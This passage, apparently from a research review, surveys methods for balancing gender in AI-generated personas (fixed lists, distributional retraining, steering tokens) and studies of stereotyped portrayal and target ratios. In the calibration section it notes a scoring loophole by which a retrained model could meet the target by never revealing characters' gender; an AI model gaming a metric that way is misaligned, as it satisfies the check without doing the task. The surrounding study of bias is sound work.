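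Every persona in the final set matches at least 90% of its tags because the researchers removed those that didn't. They don't report how many they removed, so we can't tell how often a model follows its tags. The threshold also doesn't guarantee the gender. The persona from Spain has 14 tags, so her description could miss one, including "female", and still pass. Models probably follow a stated gender more reliably than the threshold requires, since GPT-4 did so in all 300 addiction personas where the prompt gave one, but gender is easy to check separately.

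Discarding personas can also undo the balance. If the checking model rates a male midwife or a female mechanic as unlikely, it will discard more of them, and the link between gender and job will return. Keeping the assigned attributes and asking for a new description is safer.

The writing step added some bias of its own. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues counted the adjectives in the descriptions and found "dynamic" 297 times for women and 151 for men, and "resilient" 110 times for women and 45 for men. They call the differences marginal because even "dynamic" differed by only about two percentage points as a share of the adjectives in their table, though that share was still 1.8 times as high for women. "Hispanic" appeared more often for men (102 times against 75), but most likely because the program happened to draw more Hispanic men, not because of the writing. The researchers suggest adding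 personality tags such as "analytical" to even out the language, but they did not test this.

*DEEPPERSONA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach for much longer profiles. Its program takes age, gender, occupation and location from tables, because models tend to fall back on the majority culture when they choose these details themselves. The program also picks at random whether the person's values are positive, negative or neutral. The model then writes the values, an attitude to life and up to three life stories, and infers hobbies from the stories. Finally, the program selects further attributes from a collection of about 8,500, and the model fills them in. The profiles worked best with 200 to 250 attributes.

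Wang and colleagues compared their personas' survey answers with those of real people in six countries. The personas' answers were generally closer to real people's than answers from two simpler methods were. They did not test gender balance, which depends only on the table. But the model still writes each persona's values, attitude and life story, and the prompts for all three include the persona's gender.

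### One hundred personas

A program that draws each gender at random won't usually produce an exact split. If it makes *n* independent draws, each with a probability *p* of a woman, the standard deviation of the number of women is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

If each persona's gender is drawn independently with even odds, the number of women in a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. About 73% of such sets would have 45 to 55 women, and only about 8% would have exactly 50.

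The problem is worse within each occupation. If the 100 personas cover ten occupations with ten people each, then on average, about one occupation per set will have at least eight people of the same gender.

A fixed list avoids this. For ten personas in each of ten occupations, the steps are:

1. Make a list with 100 rows, ten for each occupation. In each group of ten, enter "woman" in five rows and "man" in the other five.
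2. Add the other attributes, such as age, without reference to gender. To keep ages balanced too, give the women and the men in each occupation the same five ages.
3. Send one request for each row and state everything in it, for example "Write a persona of a 46-year-old female electrician."
4. Check that the name and pronouns match the row. If they don't, request that row again.

The list can fit in a spreadsheet, and it works for other targets. Women are 23% of American chefs, so a designer who wanted to match that share would enter 23 women in 100 rows. Small groups can't match a percentage as precisely, and with ten chefs the closest match is two women. The list can also include a set number of non-binary people.

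This method requires control over every prompt. A company that runs a persona tool can automatically add a gender to each request, but the developer of a general chatbot can't know which requests should get one or what gender ratio users want. It could make sense for such a developer to change the model itself.

### Retraining GPT-2

The goal of retraining is a model that writes about women and men in the desired ratio even when the prompt doesn't mention gender. Ordinary training with rewards is poorly suited to this, because it scores each text separately and so can't penalise a model for writing nearly all its biographies about men.

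Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, therefore set a target for the average over all texts. In their notation, φ(*x*) is 1 if the text *x* is about a woman and 0 if it isn't, and the average of φ has to be 0.5. Many models would meet that target, including one that writes the same two biographies for ever. They look for the one closest to the original model, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

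KL(*p*, *a*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*) / *a*(*x*))

Here *a*(*x*) is the probability of a text under the original model and *p*(*x*) its probability under the new one. The divergence is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. The closest distribution that meets the target has a simple form:

*p*(*x*) ∝ *a*(*x*) × *e*^(λφ(*x*))

The method multiplies the probability of every text about a woman by the same factor, *e*^λ, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. In their experiment, a version of GPT-2 trained on biographies wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. An even split would need a factor of 0.926 / 0.074, or about 12.5.

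By design, the method corrects how often women and men appear but leaves their portrayal unchanged. It multiplies the probability of every text about a woman by the same factor, so the biographies of women keep the same probabilities relative to one another, and so do those of men. If the original model mostly described women by their families, the ideal retrained model would describe them that way just as often.

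The formula gives probabilities for whole texts, but GPT-2 writes one token at a time, so the researchers had to train it to approximate the ideal distribution. They had it write texts, weighted each one by how much more likely it should be, and used the weighted texts to adjust the model. *Debiasing large pretrained language models using distributional control* (Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa, 2021) reports that the share of women rose from 7.4% to 36.7%, which narrowed the gap to an even split from about 43 percentage points to 13. The researchers think there may be a trade-off between meeting a target and staying close to the original model. When the target was to include a certain word in every text, reward training met it more often, but the texts became repetitive and less fluent.

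### Calibrating a newer model

In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) applied the same idea to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024. They asked for children's stories with openings such as "Once upon a time there was a lawyer named", and only 18% of the lawyers were women. They first added a sentence to the prompt asking for male and female characters with "roughly EQUAL PROBABILITIES". This reduced the imbalance but left much of it, as we would expect from the failure to randomise across separate requests.

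They then retrained the model to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = (average of *h* − target)² + λ × KL(new model, original model)

For each story, *h* is 1 if the character is a woman, −1 if the character is a man and 0 if the gender is unclear. The target is zero for every profession. With 18 women and 82 men in 100 stories, the average is −0.64 and the first term is 0.41. With 45 women and 55 men, the first term falls to 0.01. The second term penalises the model for moving away from the original, and λ (a different quantity from the one in the GPT-2 formula) sets the size of the penalty.

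At each training step, the model wrote 64 stories for each of eight professions. Even a balanced model would produce exactly 32 women and 32 men only about 10% of the time, so the first term would penalise it for chance variation. Smith and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of that variation from it.

They call this version "relax" and compare it with a second version, "reward". The reward version estimates the ideal distribution from the original model's own stories, as Khalifa and colleagues did, then trains the model towards it. They also ran the older method on the same task. The reward version did slightly better than the older method while staying just as close to the original model. The relax version left less than a third of the older method's imbalance, but it moved further from the original model. The example stories they print don't look worse after training.

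After retraining, gender balance improved in four of six professions that were not part of the training and worsened in the other two. A developer would therefore have to check many professions, including those where the original model was already fairly balanced.

The scoring also has a loophole. An unclear gender counts as zero, so a model could meet the target perfectly by never revealing anyone's gender. One story from the retrained model never uses a pronoun for its main character, a teacher called Ray, although the scoring could still infer a gender from the name. One story alone doesn't show that the model learned to hide gender, but a developer who used the method for personas should count the unclear cases too.

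### Steering tokens

Jiang and colleagues added markers for male and female, which they call "steering tokens", to the model's vocabulary. The model first draws a token and then writes an answer to match. They tried this on four small open models from 2024, using 25 British and 14 American groups of occupations.

The training data included 100 answers per occupation in the target ratio. If the target was 99% men, for example, 99 answers were male and one was female. Each answer came with a rejected alternative of the other gender, and both began with the matching steering token.

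The loss has two parts. The first compares the target probability of each steering token, *P*\*, with the model's own probability, *P*:

Σ *P*\*(token) × log(*P*\*(token) / *P*(token))

If the target is even and the model gives the male token a probability of 0.9, this comes to 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1), or about 0.51. It falls to zero when both tokens have a probability of 0.5. The second part is meant to tie the rest of the answer to the token. It uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes the accepted answers more likely than they were in the original model and the rejected ones less likely.

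For the main comparison, the researchers asked about each occupation 100 times, using different wordings of questions such as "What is the gender of the [occupation]?" The table shows how far, on average, the answers for the American occupations were from an even gender split.

| Model | No instruction | Ratio stated in the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | Preference training | Steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
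| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.306 | 0.409 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.061 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.300 | 0.220 | 0.080 | 0.500 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.356 | 0.237 | 0.049 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.269 | 0.338 | 0.086 | 0.500 | 0.075 |

Stating the ratio in the prompt helped two of the models and made the other two worse. The researchers also tested British occupations and real-world targets. Stating the ratio widened the gap in 11 of the 16 combinations of model, country and target. Telling the models to follow real-world statistics, without giving any, widened the gap in all eight cases they tested.

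Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on the balanced answers alone, with no steering tokens or rejected alternatives. It did slightly better than steering tokens on the two larger models. Its gaps there, 0.051 and 0.049, are close to the best possible result, because even a fair coin would average a gap of 0.04 over 100 answers. The more elaborate method therefore seems to add little when the goal is an even split on a question this simple.

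Steering tokens did better when the target was the real share of women in each occupation. Their average gap across the four models was 0.105 for the American occupations, compared with 0.196 for ordinary fine-tuning. In one comparison, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's share of women among software developers from 8% to 2%, although the real American share is about 21%.

The preference training in the table is direct preference optimization, a common post-training method that teaches a model to favour one answer in each pair. After this training, all four models had a gap of 0.500, meaning they gave everyone in an occupation the same gender. Jiang and colleagues explain that the method pushes a model towards a single best answer. A developer who tries to correct gender balance with standard preference training could therefore make it much worse.

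To check that the models had not just memorised the ratios, the researchers trained them on British occupations and tested them on American ones. With steering tokens, the gaps were 0.10 or less for real-world targets and between 0.05 and 0.13 for an even split. The training hardly affected the Qwen models' scores on four tests of general abilities such as mathematics and instruction following.

### From a one-word answer to a story

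Naming a gender is a much simpler task than writing a persona. In the task closest to persona writing, Jiang and colleagues asked for a short story about a day in the life of someone in each occupation, and the benefit of training with steering tokens nearly vanished. With an even split as the target for the American occupations, the gap stayed at 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 0.38 to 0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B. Stating the ratio in the prompt did slightly better, with a gap of 0.35 for both models, but neither method came near an even split.

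Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's existing associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in longer texts. But Smith and colleagues did reduce the imbalance in stories, and two differences in their method might explain why. They scored stories the model wrote during training, so the loss measured the gender of the finished character. Jiang and colleagues trained on prepared answers, and the first part of their loss measured only the steering token. Smith and colleagues also used an opening that ended in "named", so the model had to choose a first name almost immediately. Many personas begin with a name too, which may make them easier to balance by retraining than an open-ended story, though no experiment has tested this.

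### Cost and access

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program assigns gender | Control over each prompt | A list, plus one request per persona | No effect on prompts that other people write |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The model's weights | 100 prepared answers per occupation | Uneven targets, and little effect in stories |
| Steering tokens | The model's weights and vocabulary | Accepted and rejected answers, plus a special loss | Little effect on gender in stories |
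| Calibration (Smith and colleagues) | The model's weights | Six hours on one high-end graphics processor per run | Some occupations outside the training get worse |

Calibration may take longer than six hours, because a developer may need several runs to find a good value of λ. Each run adjusted only 110 million of the model's nine billion parameters, but it used about 100,000 stories. All the retraining results for current kinds of assistants come from models with nine billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how well these methods would work on the largest models.

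For a designer who writes the prompts, the fixed list is better than retraining in almost every respect. It works with closed models, costs almost nothing, and lets the designer change the ratio by editing a column, whereas a retrained model would need more training. Even perfect retraining would only give each new persona the right probability of being a woman. Unless the personas come from a single batch request, the number of women in a set of 100 would still vary by about five either way, so a designer who needs exactly 50 would have to use a list.

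## Whether equal numbers change how women and men are portrayed

A fixed list can guarantee 50 women and 50 men, but it doesn't control how the model describes them. Researchers can test whether equal numbers are enough by stating each character's gender, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and comparing the texts about women with the texts about men. Such studies usually request as many women as men, and they consistently find that models describe the two groups differently. The differences are obvious when the prompt says little except who the person is, and much smaller in ordinary stories.

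### Words that set women apart

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, developed the best-known test of this kind. The name comes from linguistics. People often treat one group as the default and label the others, as when a newspaper writes "a footballer" for a man and "a female footballer" for a woman. The labelled group is "marked". Cheng and colleagues treated men and White people as the unmarked defaults and looked for the words that set other groups apart, in four steps:

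1. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 six prompts, such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered men, women and non-binary people of five ethnicities. Each model wrote 90 personas for each of the 15 groups, which made 2,700 in all.
2. They compared how often each word appeared in the personas of a marked group and in those of the unmarked group.
3. They kept only the words whose frequencies differed by more than chance would easily explain.
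4. For a group that is marked twice, such as Asian women, they kept only the words that distinguished it both from White people and from men.

The third step uses a log-odds ratio. Suppose a word appears *a* times among *A* words about women and *b* times among *B* words about men. Then

δ = log(*a* / (*A* − *a*)) − log(*b* / (*B* − *b*))

and dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives a *z*-score:

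*z* = δ / √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

If "beautiful" appears 60 times in 50,000 words about women and 10 times in 50,000 words about men, δ is 1.79 and *z* is about 5.2, far above the threshold of 1.96. A word that appears three times for women and once for men has a *z* of about 0.95, so the method excludes it. The full version also adjusts the counts using the rest of the dataset, which stops rare words from producing extreme ratios.

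The words that distinguished women included "beautiful", "petite", "delicate", "grace" and "jewelry", while those for men included "beard", "jawline", "muscular", "sports" and "jeans". In one of GPT-4's personas, an Asian woman has a petite frame that lets her move through life "without drawing unnecessary attention". In another, a White man mentions that his skin sometimes reddens in the sun. Cheng and colleagues also removed pronouns and all explicit references to gender or ethnicity, then trained a simple classifier to guess the group from the remaining words. The classifier was right about 96% of the time for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5.

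Not all of these words are stereotypes, because the method picks up any reliable difference, fair or unfair. Men, for example, are more likely than women to have beards. The prompts also encourage the pattern because they give the model little to write about besides gender and ethnicity. GPT-4 rarely mentioned appearance in the addiction personas, where it had more to write about.

The study also compared the models with human writers, but only on race, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-4 stereotyped women more than a human writer would. In earlier research, White and Black Americans had described themselves and then imagined being of the other race. Cheng and colleagues gave the models the same task and counted words from published lists of stereotypes. The generated personas contained more stereotype words than the human responses did, but only favourable ones, such as "tall" and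 "athletic", while people used a wider range.

Both models are now old. GPT-3.5 wrote its personas in December 2022 and GPT-4 in May 2023.

### How a compliment can stereotype

Hardly any of this language is insulting. On a scale from −1 to 1, the personas' average sentiment was 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. None of the top distinguishing words was negative, so a filter for offensive text would let all of them through.

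Cheng and colleagues give several reasons to worry anyway. If most women in a set are described as graceful and delicate, the set reduces them to a few traits, even if each trait is pleasant. The models also used "resilient" and "resilience" mainly for Black women and other women of colour, and research has linked the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poorer health. Praising people for enduring hardship can also make the hardship seem normal.

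Replacing a stereotype with its opposite doesn't necessarily help. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women. Readers assume that men are independent, so writers rarely say it, and saying it only about women suggests that independence is notable in a woman. Cheng and colleagues suspect that such words come from developers' attempts to reduce bias. A designer who tells a model to make its women strong and independent could produce the same effect.

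### Newer models

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, applied the same method to five models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They asked the models for self-descriptions and social media profiles from the same 15 kinds of people. Male personas had few marked words and non-binary personas had the most. The method may account for part of that result, because men were the reference group for gender.

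For their second measure, which has no reference group, they converted each text into a vector and calculated the average distance between texts about the same group. Men's self-descriptions were among the most varied and non-binary people's were the least. Equal numbers would therefore not give a design team equal variety, because the tenth non-binary persona would probably add less new content than the tenth man.

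Another recent study changes only one word, which describes the listener rather than a character. In *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026), 16 models wrote bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words for a parent, teacher or other adult to tell a son or a daughter. The prompts also varied the storyteller (12 roles) and the family's country of origin (35 countries). After discarding refusals and failed outputs, the researchers had 62,873 stories.

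They counted words from published dictionaries. "Agency" covers initiative and influence, and "communion" covers warmth and cooperation. For each category they compared the rate in stories for sons, *r*ₛ, with the rate in stories for daughters, *r*_d:

*G* = log(*r*ₛ / *r*_d)

A *G* of 0.082 means the rate is 8.5% higher for sons, since *e*^0.082 = 1.085. The changes in the last column are adjusted for differences between models, countries and storytellers, so they don't exactly match the raw rates.

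| Kind of word | Per 1,000 words, for daughters | Per 1,000 words, for sons | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |

Across the pooled models, agency words were more common and communion words less common for sons, with every storyteller and in every country. The ratio of agency words to communion words was 16% higher for sons overall. It was higher in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, although the difference for Mistral 7B could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, about 49%, so more capable models aren't necessarily less stereotyped.

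These differences are reliable but small enough that a parent could read dozens of these stories without noticing them. In a 150-word story, a son gets on average about 0.4 more agency words and 0.5 fewer communion words than a daughter.

The dictionary counts are also only a rough guide to what readers perceive. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, and their judgements matched the word counts fairly well for communion (a rank correlation of 0.67), but much less well for agency (0.25) and ability (0.04). The finding about communion is therefore firmer than the findings about agency and ability. The counts also cover every character in a story. If models often write about a girl when the listener is a girl, some of the difference may come from the character's gender rather than the listener's, and the study can't separate these effects.

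Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, specified the speaker's gender. They prompted models to play a male or female worker in India, such as a teacher, and write something for the job, such as a lesson plan. The prompts covered 50 occupations and nine personality traits, each in a high and a low version. Some prompts gave no personality, and some gave no gender. Six models, including GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1, wrote 23,400 texts.

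The researchers built one average vector from sentences with stereotypically male words, such as "decisive", and another from sentences with stereotypically female words, such as "empathetic". They scored each sentence *s* by its similarity to the two:

bias(*s*) = cos(*s*, male average) − cos(*s*, female average)

A positive score means the sentence is closer to the male stereotype. The score for a whole text is the score of its most extreme sentence.

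Calling the worker male or female moved the language towards the stereotype for that gender, and the shift was larger for men. Several personality traits had a stronger effect than gender. Two of them, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), moved the language towards the male stereotype for both women and men.

Kumar and colleagues describe such shifts as amplifying bias, but for a female character they reduce it, because a ruthless saleswoman is further from the stereotype of women than a gentle one. The effects of individual traits are also hard to interpret. Agreeableness moved the language towards the male stereotype, even though the female word list includes "cooperative". This may be because the published effects seem to combine the high and low versions of each trait, and so include disagreeable characters.

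If a prompt's personality traits can outweigh its gender label, anyone using a fixed list should give the women and men the same traits, just as they would give them the same ages.

### Non-binary characters

The problem is worse when a ratio covers three groups. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, asked ChatGPT for stories about everyday experiences such as buying a car, getting through college and applying for jobs. They wrote four prompts, each in versions for a man, a woman, a non-binary person and "a person", and ran each version ten times, for a total of 40 stories per group. The examples they showed to readers came from GPT-3.5 in February 2024, so this too is evidence about an older model.

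The men mostly struggled with unemployment and rejection letters, and one was described as a provider. The women struggled with money and rejection. The word "resilience" appeared 27 times in the women's stories, while "resilient" appeared 16 times in the men's. Non-binary characters often faced problems related to being non-binary, such as being misgendered. One chose a car whose adaptability reflected "their fluid identity".

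The researchers then interviewed 25 people about the stories, nine of them non-binary or transgender. Several of those nine found the portrayals of non-binary characters condescending or stereotyped, and one said the text had turned a person into "an object of struggle". Women objected to female characters who were hesitant or emotional, though few people of any gender took offence at the stories about men and women. There were so few stories and readers that the exact counts matter less than the overall pattern. That pattern agrees with *Marked Personas*, where the words that distinguished personas of non-binary people were mostly about gender itself.

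The stories about "a person" were more generic than the others and focused less on gender, even though ChatGPT gave 37 of the 40 characters a gendered pronoun. The fixed list balances the numbers by naming a gender in every request, so it may also make the writing focus more on gender.

### Comparison with human writers

A model that writes about women and men differently is no worse than human writers if they do so to the same degree. In *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024) compared 206,226 stories by GPT-3.5 with 272,600 stories that Reddit users wrote from the same prompts. They identified each main character's gender from pronouns and scored the words attached to that character on six dimensions.

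They conclude that the two sets show similar biases. The table gives the score for female characters minus the score for male characters, calculated from their averages and expressed in standard deviations across all the stories.

| Dimension | Human writers | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Activity | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| Dominance | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Power | −0.07 | −0.15 |
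| Appearance | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Intellect | −0.04 | −0.07 |

The gaps between women and men go in the same direction for GPT-3.5 as for the human writers, and the directions for appearance and power also match what Lucy and Bamman found in GPT-3. But GPT-3.5's gap is larger on every dimension, and about twice as large for power. On every dimension except intellect, these gender gaps are small compared with the difference between GPT-3.5 and the human writers. GPT-3.5's characters were so much more powerful overall that its women scored higher on power (0.24) than the human writers' men (−0.38).

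This study did not fix gender. Some prompts implied a man or a woman and others left the choice to the writer, so part of each gap may come from the situations the prompts describe.

Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, did state the gender in their prompts and found a clearer difference between models and people. They asked three models for biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters. A classifier with about 92% accuracy on test sentences labelled each sentence as agentic (taking charge) or communal (helping and caring). In all three kinds of text, the gap between men and women was larger in the models' writing than in the comparison texts.

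The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human-written biographies and reviews were about real people, whose careers limit what a writer can say. The models had little more than a name, a gender, an ethnicity and an occupation or department. Wan and Chang couldn't find a large collection of human-written letters, so they used letters that a language model had written from detailed biographies. Those letters also had a smaller gender gap than letters written from the bare prompts. This suggests that giving a model more facts about a persona reduces stereotyping, although the two sets of letters may differ in other ways.

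### Which gender gets the trait

Some studies that seem to measure portrayal instead measure which gender a model chooses for a character. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, had five models write 148,082 children's stories that included up to six given attributes, and let the models choose the gender. Most of the attributes were traits, such as assertiveness and empathy, that psychologists have found people associate with men or with women. Chen and colleagues did much the same with occupations. Neither study shows how a model describes a woman when told to write about one.

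Masoudian and colleagues counted gendered words in each story and subtracted the female share from the male share. With no trait in the prompt, GPT-4o's gap was 0.43, so about 72% of the gendered words were male. A trait associated with women lowered that to about 61%, and a trait associated with men raised it to about 76%. The models' shifts matched the psychological research about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The count covers the whole story, so it can't show which character had the trait.

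These results still bear on portrayal, because the two questions are mathematically related. By Bayes' rule,

P(trait | woman) / P(trait | man) = [P(woman | trait) / P(man | trait)] ÷ [P(woman) / P(man)]

Suppose women are 40% of a model's characters but only 30% of its assertive ones. A woman is then (30/70) ÷ (40/60), or 0.64, times as likely as a man to be assertive. If a quota makes women half of the characters and the model describes each gender as before, that ratio stays the same, and women make up 0.64 / 1.64, or 39%, of the assertive characters.

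Equal numbers help somewhat in this example, raising the share of assertive characters who are women from 30% to 39%. The share stays below half because each woman is still less likely than each man to be described as assertive. Real models may also change how they describe characters when a prompt adds a quota, so the calculation holds only if the instruction changes nothing but the numbers of women and men.

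### Correct demographics, skewed opinions

Getting the numbers right can leave other parts of a persona badly wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, took age, sex, race and state from US census data, so the demographics of their personas were right before any model was involved. They then built four versions of the personas, with increasing amounts written by a language model:

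1. Census details alone.
2. Census details plus facts such as income and education, which the model chose from fixed categories.
3. The same plus open-ended details such as political views and leisure interests.
4. A free description that the model wrote from the census details.

In one study, researchers generated about a million personas with six models and had language models answer questions as those people. Personas based only on census data came closest to real election results. The more of a persona the model had written, the further its answers moved to the left. With free descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 presidential election, though they lost the actual one. Personas with more model-written content also increasingly preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

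This may be partly because the descriptions grew more positive as the model wrote more, with many words like "proud" and "community" and little about hardship. Yi-34B leaned right instead, so the direction of the skew depends on the model.

Li and colleagues don't break these results down by gender, so they can't show that the women drifted more than the men. The results are still a reason for caution when using balanced personas to predict opinions. They also qualify the point about the reference letters, because extra detail seems to help when it comes from facts about a person but do harm when the model makes it up.

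### Telling the model to avoid stereotypes

The obvious remedy is to add a second sentence to the prompt that asks for unbiased descriptions. Wan and Chang tested this by repeating their experiment with such an instruction. For each gender, they subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. Their bias score is the variance of that difference across genders, so zero means that women and men get the same mix. The table shows the score before and after the instruction was added.

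| Model | Biographies | Professor reviews | Reference letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 38 → 30 | 22 → 16 | 44 → 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 → 35 | 68 → 11 | 45 → 24 |
| Mistral 7B | 60 → 19 | 37 → 123 | 59 → 70 |

Wan and Chang conclude that such instructions fail to solve the problem and often make it worse. The results for gender alone are more encouraging, since the score fell in seven of the nine cases. Most of the scores that got worse were for race or for race and gender combined, which rose in nine of 18 cases. An instruction that helps women as a group may therefore still leave Black women worse off.

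Variance also exaggerates changes, because it squares the differences. In ChatGPT's letters it fell by more than nine tenths, from 44 to 3, but the difference between women and men shrank by roughly three quarters. The score doesn't show the direction of the difference either, so Mistral's jump to 123 could mean that it described women as even more communal than before, or that it overcorrected and made them far more agentic than men.

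Li and colleagues also tried several prompts that encouraged neutrality and discouraged stereotypes when the models answered questions as the personas, but none substantially changed the results. That test concerned the accuracy of opinions, so it is only indirect evidence about how models describe women and men.

Changing how the prompt conveys gender may work better than asking the model to be fair. Lutz and colleagues compared nine prompt formats, based on those in 47 earlier papers. Giving the model a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", produced less stereotyped text than describing the person as "a Hispanic woman". Presenting the person's details as answers in an interview also helped. This is probably because explicit labels are more closely tied to generalisations about groups in the training text.

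This suggests an easy change to the fixed list, which is to replace gender labels with titles and surnames. "Write a persona of Ms Hughes, a 46-year-old electrician" specifies the gender as clearly as "a female electrician" but draws less attention to it. Lutz and colleagues tested personas defined only by gender and ethnicity, so the benefit may be smaller when the prompt also gives an occupation. A surname can also suggest an ethnicity, which the designer would then have to balance too.

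### The missing experiment

A search found no studies that measured how women and men were portrayed before and after a request for equal numbers. Dimgba and colleagues tested such a request but compared the wording only across ethnicities. Wan and Chang's test comes closest, but it used an instruction about bias, not numbers, and models that are now old.

The baseline prompts for this comparison should state each character's gender without mentioning balance. Without any instruction about gender, models often give everyone in an occupation the same one. If all the nurses in the baseline set are women, there are no male nurses to compare with those in the balanced set. Every prompt should also ask for the same number of characters, because characters written in a batch get shorter descriptions than characters written alone.

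| Prompt | What it would test |
|---|---|
| 24 nurses, with each one's gender stated | How the model describes women and men when it has no choice of gender |
| 24 nurses, "half women and half men" | Whether asking for balance changes the descriptions |
| The same, plus an instruction against stereotypes | Whether the second sentence adds anything |
| 24 nurses, with titles and surnames instead of genders | Whether a less explicit cue works better |

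The researchers would run these prompts for many occupations and score each description on, say, the share of sentences in which the character takes the initiative. If *M* and *W* are the average scores for men and women, the effect of an instruction is

(*M* − *W*) after − (*M* − *W*) before

If men score 40% and women 30% in the baseline, and 38% and 34% with the instruction, the gap has narrowed from 10 points to 4. A second measure could be how often readers correctly guess each character's gender when names and pronouns are hidden. Accuracy close to 50% would mean that the descriptions no longer reveal gender.

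The sample would have to be large, because the gaps in stories are small. Suppose the baseline gap is 0.2 standard deviations, like GPT-3.5's gap for appearance, and the instruction halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% level, a study would need about

(5.6 / 0.1)² ≈ 3,100

women and as many men for each prompt. With 12 of each in a batch, that is about 260 batches per prompt, or more if characters in the same batch resemble one another.

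## Which gender ratio to aim for

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Whether that is too many depends on what you compare it with. Women are 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and equal shares would make them 50%.

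The table shows how far the share of women in each set of characters is from each of these figures, in percentage points. A plus sign means too many women. The first two rows are invented, and the last two are the extremes among the six models.

| Women among the characters | Compared with chief executives | Compared with residents | Compared with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0 | −16.8 | −17 |
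| 40% | +7 | −9.8 | −10 |
| 77% | +44 | +27.2 | +27 |
| 100% | +67 | +50.2 | +50 |

If 40% of a model's personas were women, that would be too many by the first standard and too few by the other two. The real models produce too many women by all three, but the size of the error varies a lot. Someone who wants stories to counter the image of the male executive might call 77% women a success. We can't tell from the outputs which of these views is right.

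### From a population to a target

Zheng and colleagues argue that a population statistic becomes a target only after four choices:

1. **What to judge, and for what use.** An invented executive has no true gender, so no single character can be wrong. Zheng and colleagues judge the pattern across many requests, for ordinary writing about the present-day world.
2. **Whose representation counts.** The candidates here are the residents of the place in the prompt and the people who currently hold the job.
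3. **How to divide the shares.** Every person can have equal weight, or every category can.
4. **Which data to use.** This includes the source and its list of categories.

They choose residents, give each person equal weight and use official population figures. This gives a target for the United States of 49.8% women in every job, including nursing and engineering. To call a model unfair for missing that target, they would also have to assume that distance from it measures unfairness, which they list as a separate step.

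Zheng and colleagues reject workforce shares as a target for invented personas because those shares are partly the result of schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination. The figures may be accurate, but that doesn't mean invented executives should match them. They would accept workforce shares if the stated aim were to reproduce a workforce, as in a simulation or a historical reconstruction.

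The second choice is the weakest part of the argument. The prompt names a job and a place, but the paper uses only the place to decide whose representation counts. It concedes that the wording doesn't require this and adopts it as a premise. But a request for a chief executive in the United States could just as easily be about chief executives. The paper replies that the model is inventing a character, not sampling a real worker. That is true, but the model isn't sampling a real resident either, so the reply gives no reason to prefer the place over the job.

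A moral view separates the two groups, namely that a model shouldn't treat part of the public as incompatible with a role without a good reason. This view is reasonable, but someone who already thinks workforce shares are the honest target has little reason to accept it. Zheng and colleagues list other groups that might be relevant for different uses, including citizens, speakers of a language, the intended audience and the people exposed to the system. Many persona prompts don't name a place.

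Most of these choices matter little for gender. In the 12 countries studied, women make up between 48% (India) and 51% (South Africa) of the population, and they are probably close to half of a country's citizens or the speakers of its main language too. The practical choice is between aiming for roughly half women and matching a particular group where women's share is far from half, such as a workforce or a product's users. The choice of population matters much more for race and religion, where groups differ greatly in size.

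### How far newer models are from half

Zheng and colleagues turned their argument into a benchmark called AP-Bench. The six models wrote 51,840 stories and character descriptions about doctors, nurses, engineers, teachers, chief executives and cleaners. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's shares, *q*, and the target shares, *P*. It compares both with their average, *M*, using the KL divergence:

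JSD(*q*, *P*) = ½ KL(*q*, *M*) + ½ KL(*P*, *M*)

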